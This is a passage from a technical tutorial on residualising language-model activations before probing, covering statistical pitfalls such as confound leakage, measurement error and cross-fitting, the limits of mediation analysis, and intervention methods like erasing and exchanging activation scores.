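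Before country was removed, the within-country correlations were lower, at 0.35 and 0.23, probably because the original probe gained far more from separating countries than from ordering places within them. Removing country therefore helped with studying the finer detail. For the broader question of whether the model represents where places are, it was over-adjustment, because knowing that Lyon is in France is part of knowing where Lyon is.

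Labels that people assign to the input call for the same judgement. Kazei's richest text baseline included an annotator's category for the expected difficulty of each question. For one target, Kazei left this category out of the comparison, presumably because it was too close to the target itself. That is defensible, but a researcher who makes such exclusions after seeing the scores can make almost any failure look like a success. It is safest to decide beforehand which features describe the input and which already supply part of what the activations are being tested for, and to report the scores with and without any that could be either.

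## How statistical errors create a false residual gain

A probe on the residuals can score above chance even when the activations predict nothing beyond the chosen features. The subtraction may leave part of a feature in the residuals or add new traces of it, the features may be noisy, and a careless fit or test can distort the score. Most of these errors inflate the residual gain, but some hide a real gain.

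### Curved dependence on the features

Suppose two activations depend on prompt length and nothing else. Both rise with length and then level off, the first at 300 tokens and the second at 200. A linear first stage leaves these residuals:

| Length (hundreds of tokens) | First activation | Second activation | First residual | Second residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
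| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Both residuals have zero covariance with length, but each length has its own pair of residual values, so a decision tree or small neural network could recover the length exactly and predict whatever length predicts. A linear probe can't do this, but it could still use the first residual, which peaks at medium lengths, to predict a target that is most common in medium-length prompts.

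A researcher can check whether the first stage needs to be nonlinear by trying to predict the removed features from held-out residuals, using the same kind of model as the final probe. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* includes a check of this kind, testing whether brain scans corrected for sex and recruitment site still predicted either one. Traces of length left in the residuals can't raise the conditional gain if the baseline already predicts as well as length allows.

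### Confound leakage

Removing a feature can also add information about it that the activations did not contain. Suppose an activation is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 in prompts with code and 0.51 in prompts without. It barely predicts whether a prompt contains code. Subtracting each group's average gives residuals of −0.50 and 0.50 for prompts with code, and −0.51 and 0.49 for the others, so every residual identifies its group.

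Hamdan, Love and colleagues demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage* (2022) with data on whether bank customers would open a term deposit. They used the most extreme confound possible, the target itself, and regressed it out of every feature. The AUC of a small decision tree then rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

Hamdan and colleagues tested whether the removal had uncovered a genuine signal that something else had masked. They first shuffled each feature across customers, which destroyed any link with the target. The tree then scored 0.52 before the removal and 0.98 after it, so the removal itself must have supplied the information.

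They also simulated a regression with a more ordinary confound, a yes-or-no variable that affected both a feature and a numerical target that were otherwise unrelated. Removing the variable should have lowered the tree's R² to zero, but it raised it from 0.29 to 0.42. Predicting the target from the variable itself would give an R² of about 0.50, so the residual contained most of the variable's information about the target.

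Hamdan and colleagues identify two mechanisms:

- **Limited precision.** When a feature takes only a few distinct values, as in the code example, the subtraction shifts them by slightly different amounts in each group. Rounding a random feature to one decimal place was enough to raise R² from −0.08 to 0.70 after removal of the target.
- **Non-normal distributions.** In the simulated regression, the feature had two peaks in one group. The subtraction moved the other group's values into the gap between them, where a tree could pick them out.

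Removing the target raised the scores of decision trees on eight of ten benchmark datasets, random forests and small neural networks on seven each, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five. With weaker simulated confounds, which correlated with the target at 0.2 to 0.8, random forests showed signs of leakage on five of the ten datasets.

In a medical example with no artificial confound, Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 measurements of speech in 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out only the depression score raised it to 0.91. When they shuffled the measurements first, regressing out the depression score still gave an AUC of 0.84. In the simulations, leakage grew with the number of features, and many probing studies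 have thousands of activations but only a few hundred examples.

Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, though they don't rule it out. A linear probe can't recover the removed feature from these traces because the residuals are guaranteed to have zero covariance with it. This protection is weaker if the target has a curved relationship with the feature, and it disappears if a nonlinear step comes between the residuals and the probe. Sparse activations, such as those of transcoders, look especially risky for nonlinear probes. If an activation is exactly zero for most prompts, subtracting the linear fit turns each zero into −(a + bx), which reveals the feature x.

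A probe score that rises after the input features are removed from the activations is a warning sign of leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes a small rise of this kind to leakage from sex, age and education. But removing a feature that acts as noise can also raise the score legitimately. To tell the two apart, a researcher can shuffle the activations, residualise them and retrain the probe. Any score above chance then points to leakage.

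This check can miss some leaks. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) report that shuffling gave an R² of −0.01 in the simulated regression, because it erased the difference between the two groups' distributions that caused the leak. When they shuffled only within each group, R² again rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Within-group shuffling is impractical when the features are continuous or numerous. The 2022 version also proposed predicting the target from the first stage's fitted values, which gave an AUC of 1.0 on the bank data. But the fitted values contain information only about the removed variable, so a high score shows that the variable predicts the target, not that it has leaked.

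The conditional gain is the better safeguard. In the simulated regression, a predictor that already had the yes-or-no variable would gain nothing from the residual.

### Measurement error in the features

Suppose an activation exactly equals a prompt's true length L, scaled to variance 1, and L correlates at 0.6 with the target. The researcher has only a noisy measurement of length, X = L + e, where e is random error with variance 0.25. The measurement therefore has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance comes from true length.

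The first-stage slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the residual is

R = L − 0.8(L + e) = 0.2L − 0.8e

Its variance is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 and its covariance with the target is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which gives

R²(Y on R) = 0.12² / 0.20 = 0.072

The activation contains only length, so this gain is entirely false. The residual has zero correlation with measured length but still correlates at 0.45 with true length. The false R² in this setup is (1 − reliability) × 0.6², so a reliability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.18.

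None of the safeguards described so far would detect this. The probe is linear, more data would not shrink the error, and the conditional gain is the same 0.072 (0.36 for the activation and measured length together, minus 0.288 for measured length alone).

A token count from the model's own tokenizer has no measurement error if the researcher wants to remove length, but it is a noisy measure when it stands in for something else, such as difficulty. Human ratings are also noisy. If a second annotator rates the same problems independently, the correlation between the two sets of ratings estimates their reliability. Including both sets in the first stage would raise the reliability from 0.8 to 0.89 and lower the false R² from 0.072 to 0.04. A gain that shrinks like this as the measurement improves is probably at least partly false.

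### Fitting the first stage badly

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte classified 217 people as men or women from brain scans while controlling for brain size, which correlates with sex at about 0.6 (*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, 2018). When they fitted the first stage on everyone before splitting the data, the classifier did worse than chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter analyses. When they fitted it only on the training part of each split and applied it to both parts, every score was above chance but below the uncorrected score.

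The below-chance scores arise because least squares makes the residuals' covariance with the removed feature exactly zero across all the examples used in the fit. If that feature closely tracks the target, the residuals' covariance with the target is also close to zero across those examples. A positive relationship in the training part then requires a negative one in the test part, so the classifier learns a rule that is wrong for the test examples. In simulations with pure noise, 1,000 features and a confound that matched the target perfectly, accuracy fell to 0%. Fitting the regression within each split kept accuracy at chance.

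Fitting a separate regression on the test examples is also a mistake. The training and test residuals then come from regressions with different slopes, so the probe is trained on one kind of residual and scored on another.

Matching can introduce the opposite bias if it discards examples. Snoek and colleagues dropped up to 46% of the participants to make brain size nearly unrelated to the target, and many scores rose. The procedure tended to discard people who were hard to classify. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong, compared with 20% of those retained.

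Too large a ridge penalty leaves part of each feature in the residuals, and a probe can combine these parts across many activations. Suppose 100 activations each correlate at 0.8 with prompt length, and the rest of their variation is independent noise. Length correlates at 0.6 with the target, and the activations predict nothing about the target beyond what length predicts. A penalty of 0.25 lowers the first-stage slope from 0.8 to 0.64, which leaves 0.16 of length in each residual.

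One such residual predicts the target with an R² of only 0.02, but a probe that averages all 100 cancels most of the noise and can reach 0.32. Length alone would give 0.36, so removing it from the activations has barely reduced what the probe can predict. A penalty chosen to predict the activations well may therefore be much too strong for removing the features.

An unpenalised first stage with many features fits the noise in its training examples. With 400 examples and 200 normally distributed features, the training residuals have about half the variance of the true residuals, while the test residuals have about twice the variance. This mismatch between the probe's training and test data is more likely to hide a real gain than to create a false one.

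### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting prevents the first stage from shrinking the residuals of the examples it was trained on. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), which introduced the name, uses it to estimate causal effects. In a simulation there, overfitting pushed the estimates well away from the true value, and sample splitting removed the bias completely. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) calls the underlying problem "double-dipping", because the same data serve two tasks. In a probing study, the researcher:

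1. sets aside the test examples;
2. divides the training examples into, say, five folds;
3. fits the first stage on four folds and uses it to compute the residuals of the fifth;
4. repeats this until every fold has residuals from a regression fitted on the other four;
5. trains the probe on all these residuals together;
6. fits one more first stage on all the training examples, uses it to compute the test residuals, and scores the probe on them.

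Cross-fitting makes each training residual resemble a test residual, because it comes from a regression that was not fitted on that example. It also lets every training example contribute to both the first stage and the probe. With a single feature and hundreds of examples, cross-fitting changes almost nothing, so fitting the first stage on the training part is enough. Di Cicco used this simpler approach for prompt length, and *Family lexicon*, a study of language models and the brain, used it for the length of people's and places' names.

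Cross-fitting doesn't correct for an excessive penalty. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) pairs it with an estimating formula that is little affected by small first-stage errors. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports that cross-fitting brought relatively little benefit without such a formula in its simulations. For a linear probe, the equivalent is to residualise the target as well as the activations, which makes the result a partial R². In the example of 100 activations, doing so with the same penalty cuts the false R² from 0.32 to 0.02, because the error now depends on the product of the small input signals left in the activations and the target.

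### Layer selection and near-duplicate examples

Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the score even when every earlier step is correct. Suppose none of a model's 36 layers has residuals that predict the target, and the test set contains 36 solved and 53 unsolved tasks. Each layer's AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers varied independently, the highest AUC would average about 0.63. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a residual AUC of 0.6 from the best layer would still be weak evidence.

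The remedy is to choose the layer, token position and penalty by cross-validation within the training set, as Di Cicco did for the layer. The best layer can vary widely between splits. In *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, the best layer for one model on one task was 8, 12, 9, 7 and 4 in five splits, and it beat the runner-up by an average of only 0.17 percentage points.

Near-duplicates can also create a false gain. If a dataset contains several versions of the same programming task, a random split will put some in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can then memorise the task's distinctive pattern in the residuals and repeat its training label. Residualising on length or word counts won't prevent this, because two versions of a task share much more than those features describe.

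All versions of a task should stay in the same split, and in the same fold during cross-fitting. To check for missed duplicates, researchers can give each known group of related examples one random label and rerun the analysis. A score above chance means the probe is recognising groups that appear on both sides of the split.

### A model design from brain recordings

*Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* combines most of these precautions, but it removes final-layer features rather than input features. A gain therefore doesn't show that an earlier layer predicts anything beyond what the brain recording predicts.

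The researchers kept each participant's recordings in a single split and chose the layer on development data. They computed cross-fitted residuals with folds of participants, then added them to the final-layer features. With both layers compressed to 200 dimensions, this improved predictions in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task.

As a control, they shuffled the residuals among each participant's trials and retrained the probe, repeating this 20 times. The shuffled residuals had the same distribution and number of dimensions but were no longer matched to the right trials. The probe performed better with the real residuals than with the shuffled ones in 13 of the 15 combinations, with confidence intervals that exclude zero.

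Using shuffled residuals as a control can make the gain look larger than it is. On a task based on the brain's response to faces, the model CBraMod gained 9.6 points over the baseline but 12.1 points over the shuffled residuals. The shuffled residuals lowered the score by 2.5 points because they added 200 useless inputs to the probe. With both layers at full size, the gain over the baseline vanishes, but the real residuals still scored 3.2 points higher than the shuffled ones. Scoring higher than the control is therefore not enough to show a gain unless the real residuals also improve on the baseline.

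Shuffling the residuals also can't detect confound leakage, because it scrambles any leaked information too. A test for leakage has to shuffle the activations before residualising them. Leakage is unlikely to explain the gains here, because the main probe was linear and already had the final-layer features.

The researchers also replaced the linear first stage with two neural networks. On the same task, the gain was 8.4 points with the smaller network and 9.9 with the larger, compared with 9.6 with ridge regression. This is some evidence that the gain doesn't come from nonlinear effects of the inputs left in the residuals. However, the networks predicted held-out activations no better than ridge regression did, so they may have missed the same nonlinear effects.

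### Checklist

- Fit the first stage on training examples only, and cross-fit it if there are many features.
- Keep related examples in the same split and the same fold.
- Choose the layer, token position and penalties without using the test data.
- Try to predict the removed features from held-out residuals, with a model as flexible as the probe.
- Shuffle the activations before removal and rerun the analysis to look for leakage.
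- Report the conditional gain over a flexible baseline alongside the residual gain.
- Estimate the reliability of any noisy feature and calculate how large a false gain it could produce.
- Repeat the analysis with an untrained network as a random-weights control.

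## What a residual gain shows about mediation

A residual gain that passes all these checks shows that the activations predict the target beyond the chosen features. It is not evidence that the activations mediate the input's effect on the model's output, because the first stage subtracts the part of the activations through which the chosen features would act.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

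Let x be an input feature such as prompt length, h one activation, and y the model's output, for instance the score it gives to refusing a request. The indirect effect of x on y is the part that passes through h. The direct effect takes every other route through the network, and the total effect combines the two. In 1986 Baron and Kenny proposed a method for social psychology that estimates all three effects with three linear regressions:

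y = k₁ + Tx + e₁

h = a + Bx + r

y = k₂ + Dx + Gh + e₂

The regression for h is the first stage of residualising. T is the total effect, D is the direct effect, and the product BG is the indirect effect. Substituting the equation for h into the last equation gives T = D + BG. Suppose another 100 tokens raise the activation by 1.5, each unit of activation raises the refusal score by 2, and the direct effect is 1. The indirect effect is then 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the total effect is 1 + 3 = 4.

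Baron and Kenny inferred mediation only if T, B and G all differed from zero. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that the test of T is unnecessary. If the direct effect in the example were −3, the total effect T would be zero, but the activation would still transmit an effect of 3.

*Mediation analysis*, a review of how researchers have used the method, names three main issues: association, temporal order and omitted variables. In a neural network, the temporal order is known because the network computes its activations after receiving the input and before producing the output. A probe measures association, but omitted variables remain a problem.

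### The effects as counterfactuals

The regression definitions assume that effects are linear and add up. A more general approach defines each effect by comparing what would happen under different conditions. Write H(x) for the activation that input x produces, and Y(x, h) for the output if the input is x and something sets the activation to h. For a change from a reference input x* to a new input x, the effects are:

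- total effect = Y(x, H(x)) − Y(x*, H(x*))
- natural direct effect = Y(x, H(x*)) − Y(x*, H(x*))
- natural indirect effect = Y(x*, H(x)) − Y(x*, H(x*))

The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the input changes but the activation keeps its old value. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the input stays the same but the activation takes the value it would have had under the new input. Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. The name "natural direct effect" comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001. The controlled direct effect, Y(x, h) − Y(x*, h), is the change in the outcome when researchers fix the activation at a chosen value h and change only the input.

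Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only when taken with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is fixed at a normal dose.

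The same patient shows why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Let x be 1 if the patient receives the drug and h be 1 if the patient takes aspirin, with each 0 otherwise. The patient takes aspirin exactly when given the drug, so h = x, and recovers only with both, so y = Y(x, h) = x · h. The drug raises y from 0 to 1, a total effect of 1. The natural direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0, and the natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0. This indirect effect holds the drug at "not given", and on that comparison aspirin transmits none of the effect. If the drug is held at "given", the indirect effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 1, and aspirin transmits all of it. With an interaction like this, the share mediated depends on which drug condition the researcher holds fixed.

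A doctor cannot observe Y(1, H(0)), the outcome for a patient who receives the drug but uses aspirin as they would have without it. A researcher can observe it for a network by running the network on one input and inserting an activation saved from a run on another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason. But residualising uses only recorded activations, so it needs the same assumptions that doctors do.

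### What recorded data would have to satisfy

Imai and colleagues prove that recorded data can identify the natural effects under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. Let C stand for background variables that the researcher has measured and that the treatment doesn't affect. The assumption has three parts:

- **Ignorable treatment.** Among cases with the same C, the value of x is as good as random.
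- **Ignorable mediator.** Among cases with the same C and the same x, the value of h is as good as random.
- **Overlap.** Every value of h can occur at every value of x.

In one experiment, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version raised students' concern for public order by 0.67 points and lowered their tolerance for the Klan by 0.54, though the second estimate has a standard error of 0.34. The experimenters could randomly assign the reports but not the students' concern for order. Conservative students may have been both more concerned about order and more sympathetic to the Klan, which would distort the estimated link between concern and tolerance.

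The assumption is harder to satisfy in a network. If x is the full input, the network produces exactly one activation vector for each x, so there is no overlap, and the data never show what the output would be for the same input with different activations. If x is only prompt length, activations vary among prompts of equal length because those prompts differ in other ways. Those differences can also affect the output through routes other than the activations, in which case the mediator is not ignorable.

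The assumption can hold if h includes the activations at every position of a layer that all later computation depends on, because the rest of the prompt can then affect the next token only through h. But the network's architecture already guarantees this mediation, so no regression is needed to show it.

Measuring more variables does not solve the problem either. The other activations in the same layer are post-treatment confounders, because they also depend on x, affect the output and correlate with h. Imai and colleagues note that adjusting for such variables does not identify the natural effects without a further assumption, for example that the direct effect of x is the same at every value of h.

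### The link that a residual probe estimates

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a linear regression of the output on the residual r gives the slope G. If y = Dx + Gh exactly, the residual gain is

R²(y on r) = G² · Var(r) / Var(y)

The indirect effect is BG. A residual gain therefore concerns only one link of the chain, from activation to output, and it measures only an association there. The other link, B, is what the first stage estimates and then subtracts. Writing out the output shows where the mediated effect goes:

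y = Dx + G(a + Bx) + Gr

The middle term contains BGx, the effect of x that passes through h. Residualising removes BGx from what the activation can contribute and leaves only Gr.

The table uses D = 1, G = 2 and a feature with variance 1.

| B | Variance of r | Indirect effect | Total effect | Residual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

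The activation transmits three quarters of the feature's effect in the first two rows, but the residual gain nearly disappears when the feature predicts the activation well. In the last row, the activation transmits none of the feature's effect, and the residual gain is the highest of the three.

A residual gain is relevant to whether the activation mediates the effects of parts of the input that the features omit. The residual varies because of those parts, so if G reflects a real causal effect, the activation transmits their effects. For example, someone who removes prompt length and finds a gain may have found a mediator of topic. But the probe cannot show that G is causal, and the gain is still not evidence about whether the activation mediates the effect of length.

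### The same split in nonlinear models

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a nonlinear version of this split. They study networks that predict an outcome, such as alcohol misuse, from a brain scan when a covariate such as sex or age is related to both. If H stands for the scan, X for the covariate and Y for the outcome, their model is

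E[Y | H, X] = k + f(H) + q(X)

and they divide the scan's contribution into two parts:

f(H) = E[f(H) | X] + (f(H) − E[f(H) | X])

The mediated part of f(H) is E[f(H) | X], and the residual part is the remainder. In a linear model, the mediated part changes by BG for each unit of X, which is Baron and Kenny's indirect effect. Residualising removes the mediated part. A researcher may want this, but it makes the result unsuitable as evidence of mediation.

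Pfeuffer and colleagues also show that the order of the steps matters. A predictor trained on H alone absorbs some of the covariate's direct effect, and regressing the covariate out of its predictions afterwards does not remove this bias. If h = x + r and y = h + x, where x and r are independent with variance 1, regressing y on h alone gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. Regressing x out of the predictions then leaves 1.5r, which is uncorrelated with x but 50% larger than the correct value, r. A probe retrained on the residuals has the correct slope of 1. This is a good reason to retrain an existing probe instead of correcting its output.

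### Complete mediation with no residual gain

Consider a network with one feature and one activation:

h = 2x

output = 3h

Every effect of x on the output passes through h. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises h from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 6. Holding h at 0 while raising x leaves the output at 0, so the natural direct effect is 0. Setting h to 2 while holding x at 0 raises the output to 6, so the natural indirect effect is 6.

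If the first-stage regression predicts the activation h perfectly from the inputs x, the residual is always zero, so a probe gains nothing from it. The activation can still mediate the whole effect of x on the output, so a residual gain is not necessary for mediation.

Baron and Kenny's regressions fail here too. Since h is always 2x, any D and G with D + 2G = 6 fit the data equally well, including D = 6 and G = 0, which would mean no mediation. This is the simplest case of the overlap problem. More data from the same network would not help, because h would still always equal 2x.

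Real activations are rarely an exact function of a few input features, but the more accurately an activation copies a feature, the less of it remains after the subtraction. A network may well need an accurate copy of a feature to use it. If a model refuses long prompts because one of its activations tracks length closely, residualising on length would remove most of the evidence that this activation matters.

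### A perfect residual gain with no mediation

Now take a network with two identical activations, only one of which affects the output:

h₁ = x²

h₂ = x²

output = h₁

Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Neither activation covaries with x, so the first-stage slopes are zero and both residuals are x² − 2/3. The residual of h₂ predicts the output with an R² of 1, while x alone predicts it with an R² of 0. Yet for every x, setting h₂ to zero leaves the output unchanged, whereas setting h₁ to zero makes the output zero. A residual gain of any size is therefore not sufficient for mediation.

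Improving the first stage would remove the gain from h₂, but it would not show which activation is the mediator. Adding x² to the features would reduce the residuals of both h₁ and h₂ to zero, even though h₁ mediates everything. Adding either activation to the features would remove the gain from the other. The two activations have the same values on every input, so no analysis of recorded values can tell them apart.

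The objection fails completely if both activations equal w, a part of the input that the features omit. If w is independent of x, no function of x can predict it, so h₂ keeps its perfect residual gain whatever first stage the researcher chooses.

Geiger and colleagues published a similar example to show the limits of probing. Their network receives three digits, i, j and k, and computes three hidden values:

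h₁ = i + j

h₂ = i + j + k

h₃ = k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is h₂. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The network adds all three digits at once, and neither h₁ nor h₃ has any effect on the output. But a probe can read i + j from h₁ and k from h₃ without error, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

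Residualising would not expose the mistake. Suppose the digits are independent, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the researcher removes i and j. The residual of h₃ is then k − 4.5. The features i and j explain two thirds of the variance of the output, and adding h₃ raises that to 100%. So h₃ has a conditional gain of one third and recovers all the headroom, even though the output weight on h₃ is zero.

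This network was not trained, so it can't show how common idle activations are in real networks. But it shows that even a perfect score on a probe with no statistical errors doesn't settle whether there is mediation.

### Facts that the model does not influence

If the target is a fact about the world, the activations usually can't mediate the inputs' effect on it. Suppose x is the length of a prompt describing a programming task, and w is 1 if the task involves a graph and 0 otherwise. An activation is h = x + w, and human experts rate a task as hard exactly when it involves a graph. If x and w are unrelated, regressing h on x leaves a residual equal to w minus its mean. A probe on this residual predicts the experts' ratings perfectly, even though the activation has no effect on them.

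This gain is real because the activation contains relevant information that length does not. But w drives both the activation and the ratings, and neither causes the other. Setting the activation to zero might change the code that the model writes, but it can't change how hard the experts found the task. The activation predicts difficulty beyond what length predicts, but it would be wrong to say that it "mediates the effect of the prompt on difficulty", even with unlimited data and a perfect first stage.

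The same holds for the very small model that answered YES to every logic question. Its activations predicted which conclusions were valid but could not affect whether they were valid.

Activations can mediate an effect on the target if the model's output influences it. A chatbot's activations may affect what its user does next, and Di Cicco's target, whether the model's own code passes its tests, depends on what the model writes. Any such effect has to pass through the output, so to establish it, a researcher has to show both that the activations affect the output and that the output affects the target.

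### Why the drop in score is not a share mediated

The drop from the raw to the residual score compares two sets of predictions, so it does not measure mediation. If a probe scores 0.8 on the activations and 0.2 on the residuals, it does not follow that three quarters of the signal is "mediated input". Robins and Greenland asked what fraction of a total effect passes through a pathway, for example how much of the reduction in heart attacks from stopping smoking does not depend on blood pressure. They defined that fraction by what would happen under different conditions.

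In the table below, u is an omitted part of the input, x and u are independent with variance 1, and all scores are R².

| Network | Raw score | Residual score | Drop | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2x, output = 3h | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| h = 2x, output = 6x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| h = x + u, output = h − x | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The top two networks produce identical data and therefore identical scores, although the activation transmits the whole effect of x in one and none of it in the other. In the last network, the activation transmits an effect of x, but removing x raises the probe's score, so the drop is negative. This happens because the direct effect of x cancels the indirect effect, which leaves x as noise in the activation.

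Swapping x and h also leaves the drop unchanged, but mediation has a direction, because x can affect the output through h without h affecting anything through x.

### Mediating a probe's accuracy

Claims about mediation are easier to defend when researchers state what they would change, what they would hold fixed and which outcome they would measure. Jin and Rinard (2024) do all three in *Latent Causal Probing*. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on small programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training text contained the starting grid, the final grid and the list of actions, but none of the grids in between. They then trained probes to predict, at the intermediate steps, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

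A probe might do this without the model having learned anything about robots. The activations contain the actions, so a flexible probe could learn the rules from its own training labels and execute the program itself. The rules of the grid world affect the probe's accuracy by three routes:

- the rules shape the text that trains the language model;
- the rules determine the labels that train the probe;
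- the rules determine the labels that test the probe.

Only the effect through the language model's training is evidence about what the model has learned. Let acc(M, M′) be the accuracy when rules M produced the model's training text and rules M′ produced the probe's labels. The effect through the model is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this directly would require retraining the language model on text from a world with different rules. Jin and Rinard instead keep the model and change the probe's labels, which gives acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). Their alternative rules exchange the meanings of three actions, so that "turn right" means turning left, "turn left" means moving forward and "move" means turning right. Either set of rules should be equally easy to learn for a probe that computes the grids itself. As long as acc(M, M′) is at least as high as acc(M′, M), the measured difference can't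 be larger than the effect through the model, so a positive difference is evidence that the effect exists.

The results below are for probes with one and two hidden layers. Some intermediate steps came at points where training programs could end, so the model had seen final grids at those points. The other steps came before the shortest training program ended or after the longest one did.

| Steps probed | Raw accuracy | Difference from changed rules |
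|---|---|---|
| Where training programs could end | about 48% and 51% | about 12 and 15 points |
| Earlier or later | about 52% and 58% | about 4 and 7 points |

Raw accuracy is higher for the steps the model never saw as final grids, but the effect through the model is smaller there. A probe can presumably work out the grid after two or three actions without much help from the model. This is good evidence that raw probe scores can rank representations in the wrong order, and the effect through the model is a much better measure of what the model learned.

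In this study, the cause is the set of rules behind the training text, the mediator is the representation the model learned, and the outcome is the accuracy of a probe. The claim that the representation mediates the effect of the rules on the probe's accuracy is well defined and well supported. This differs from the claim that the activations mediate a prompt's effect on the model's output. If training had produced an idle unit like h₃ in Geiger and colleagues' network, that unit would raise the probe's accuracy and count as a mediator here, even though the model's programs didn't depend on it. The model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new specifications, so it may well use the intermediate grids, but the probes don't test whether it does.

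The distinction also matters for ordinary probing. Whenever a probe receives only activations, they mediate the input's effect on its predictions by construction, so this mediation is not evidence about the model's behaviour.

### A mediation-style regression on latent vectors

In *Connectome-to-Function*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply Baron and Kenny's approach to the latent vectors of a network that generates brain wiring. They trained the network on 498 small circuits from a map of a mouse's cortex, so that it could compress each circuit into 32 numbers and generate a circuit from them. They then used each generated circuit as a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed internal connections and a trained linear output. They tested the reservoirs on remembering a sequence, predicting a chaotic system and classifying handwritten digits.

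For each task, a regression found the direction in the 32 numbers that best predicted performance. Yu and colleagues call a circuit's position along this direction α. They looked for a property of the wiring, S, that could explain why α predicts performance, F, and they measured how much the slope on α shrank when they added S to the regression:

reduction = 1 − |slope on α with S included| / |slope on α alone|

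On the memory task, S was the proportion of two-way connections that involve both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Including S cut the slope on α by 28%, from 0.757 to 0.547. In Baron and Kenny's terms, this 28% is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

The published coefficients also allow the reverse calculation, with the wiring property as the cause and α as the mediator. On the memory task, the wiring property correlates with performance at 0.698, and its slope falls by 62%, to 0.267, when the regression includes α.

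| Task | Wiring property | Reduction as published | Reduction with roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a sequence | Mixed two-way connections | 28% | 62% |
| Predicting a chaotic system | Non-normality (scope for brief amplification of small disturbances) | 37% | 53% |
| Classifying digits | Stable rank (how evenly the wiring spreads its strength over different patterns) | 30% | 65% |

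The reversed version is false, because the network generates the wiring from the latent vector. It still produces the larger reduction on all three tasks, so the size of the reduction can't establish which variable mediates which.

Yu and colleagues have a better case than most studies of this kind because they know the causal order without the regression. The latent vector determines the probabilities of the connections, and the connections determine how the reservoir behaves. So the latent vector can affect performance only through the wiring. The "direct effect" of 0.547 on the memory task, if it is causal at all, must therefore come from other properties of the same wiring. Those properties vary with the mixed two-way connections, so they may also account for some of the 28%.

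The study fairly describes its analysis as "observational" and the wiring properties as "candidate partial mediators", but the regressions don't justify its references to task-specific "structural mechanisms". They support the narrower claim that circuits with more mixed two-way connections tended to remember better, even among circuits with the same α. A researcher could test whether those connections improve memory by changing how many each circuit has, keeping the other properties as constant as possible, and running the memory task again.

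## How interventions test whether the model uses the information

As the small networks with identical activations showed, a researcher can't tell from recorded activations whether the network uses a value or only holds an unused copy of it. An intervention can show which it is. The researcher runs the network up to some layer, changes the activations there, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new output with the original.

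### Three kinds of intervention

Let h be the activations for one input, h̄ their average over many inputs, and d a direction of length 1, such as a probe's weights divided by their length. The score of h along d is d · h.

- **Erasing** sets the score to its average: h′ = h − [d · (h − h̄)] d. It estimates how much the output depends on the score varying between inputs.
- **Exchanging** gives one input, the receiver, the score of another, the donor: h′ = h + [d · (h_donor − h)] d. It estimates how the output would change if this score took a value that a real input produces. Exchanging all the activations at that point, not just one score, gives the natural indirect effect for that pair of inputs.
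- **Shifting** adds a chosen amount: h′ = h + εd. It estimates how sensitive the output is to the direction, whether or not real inputs ever vary along it.

Suppose the average score is 1 and the output is twice the score. An input with a score of 3 has an output of 6. Erasing lowers the output to 2, exchanging with a donor whose score is −1 gives −2, and shifting by 0.5 gives 7.

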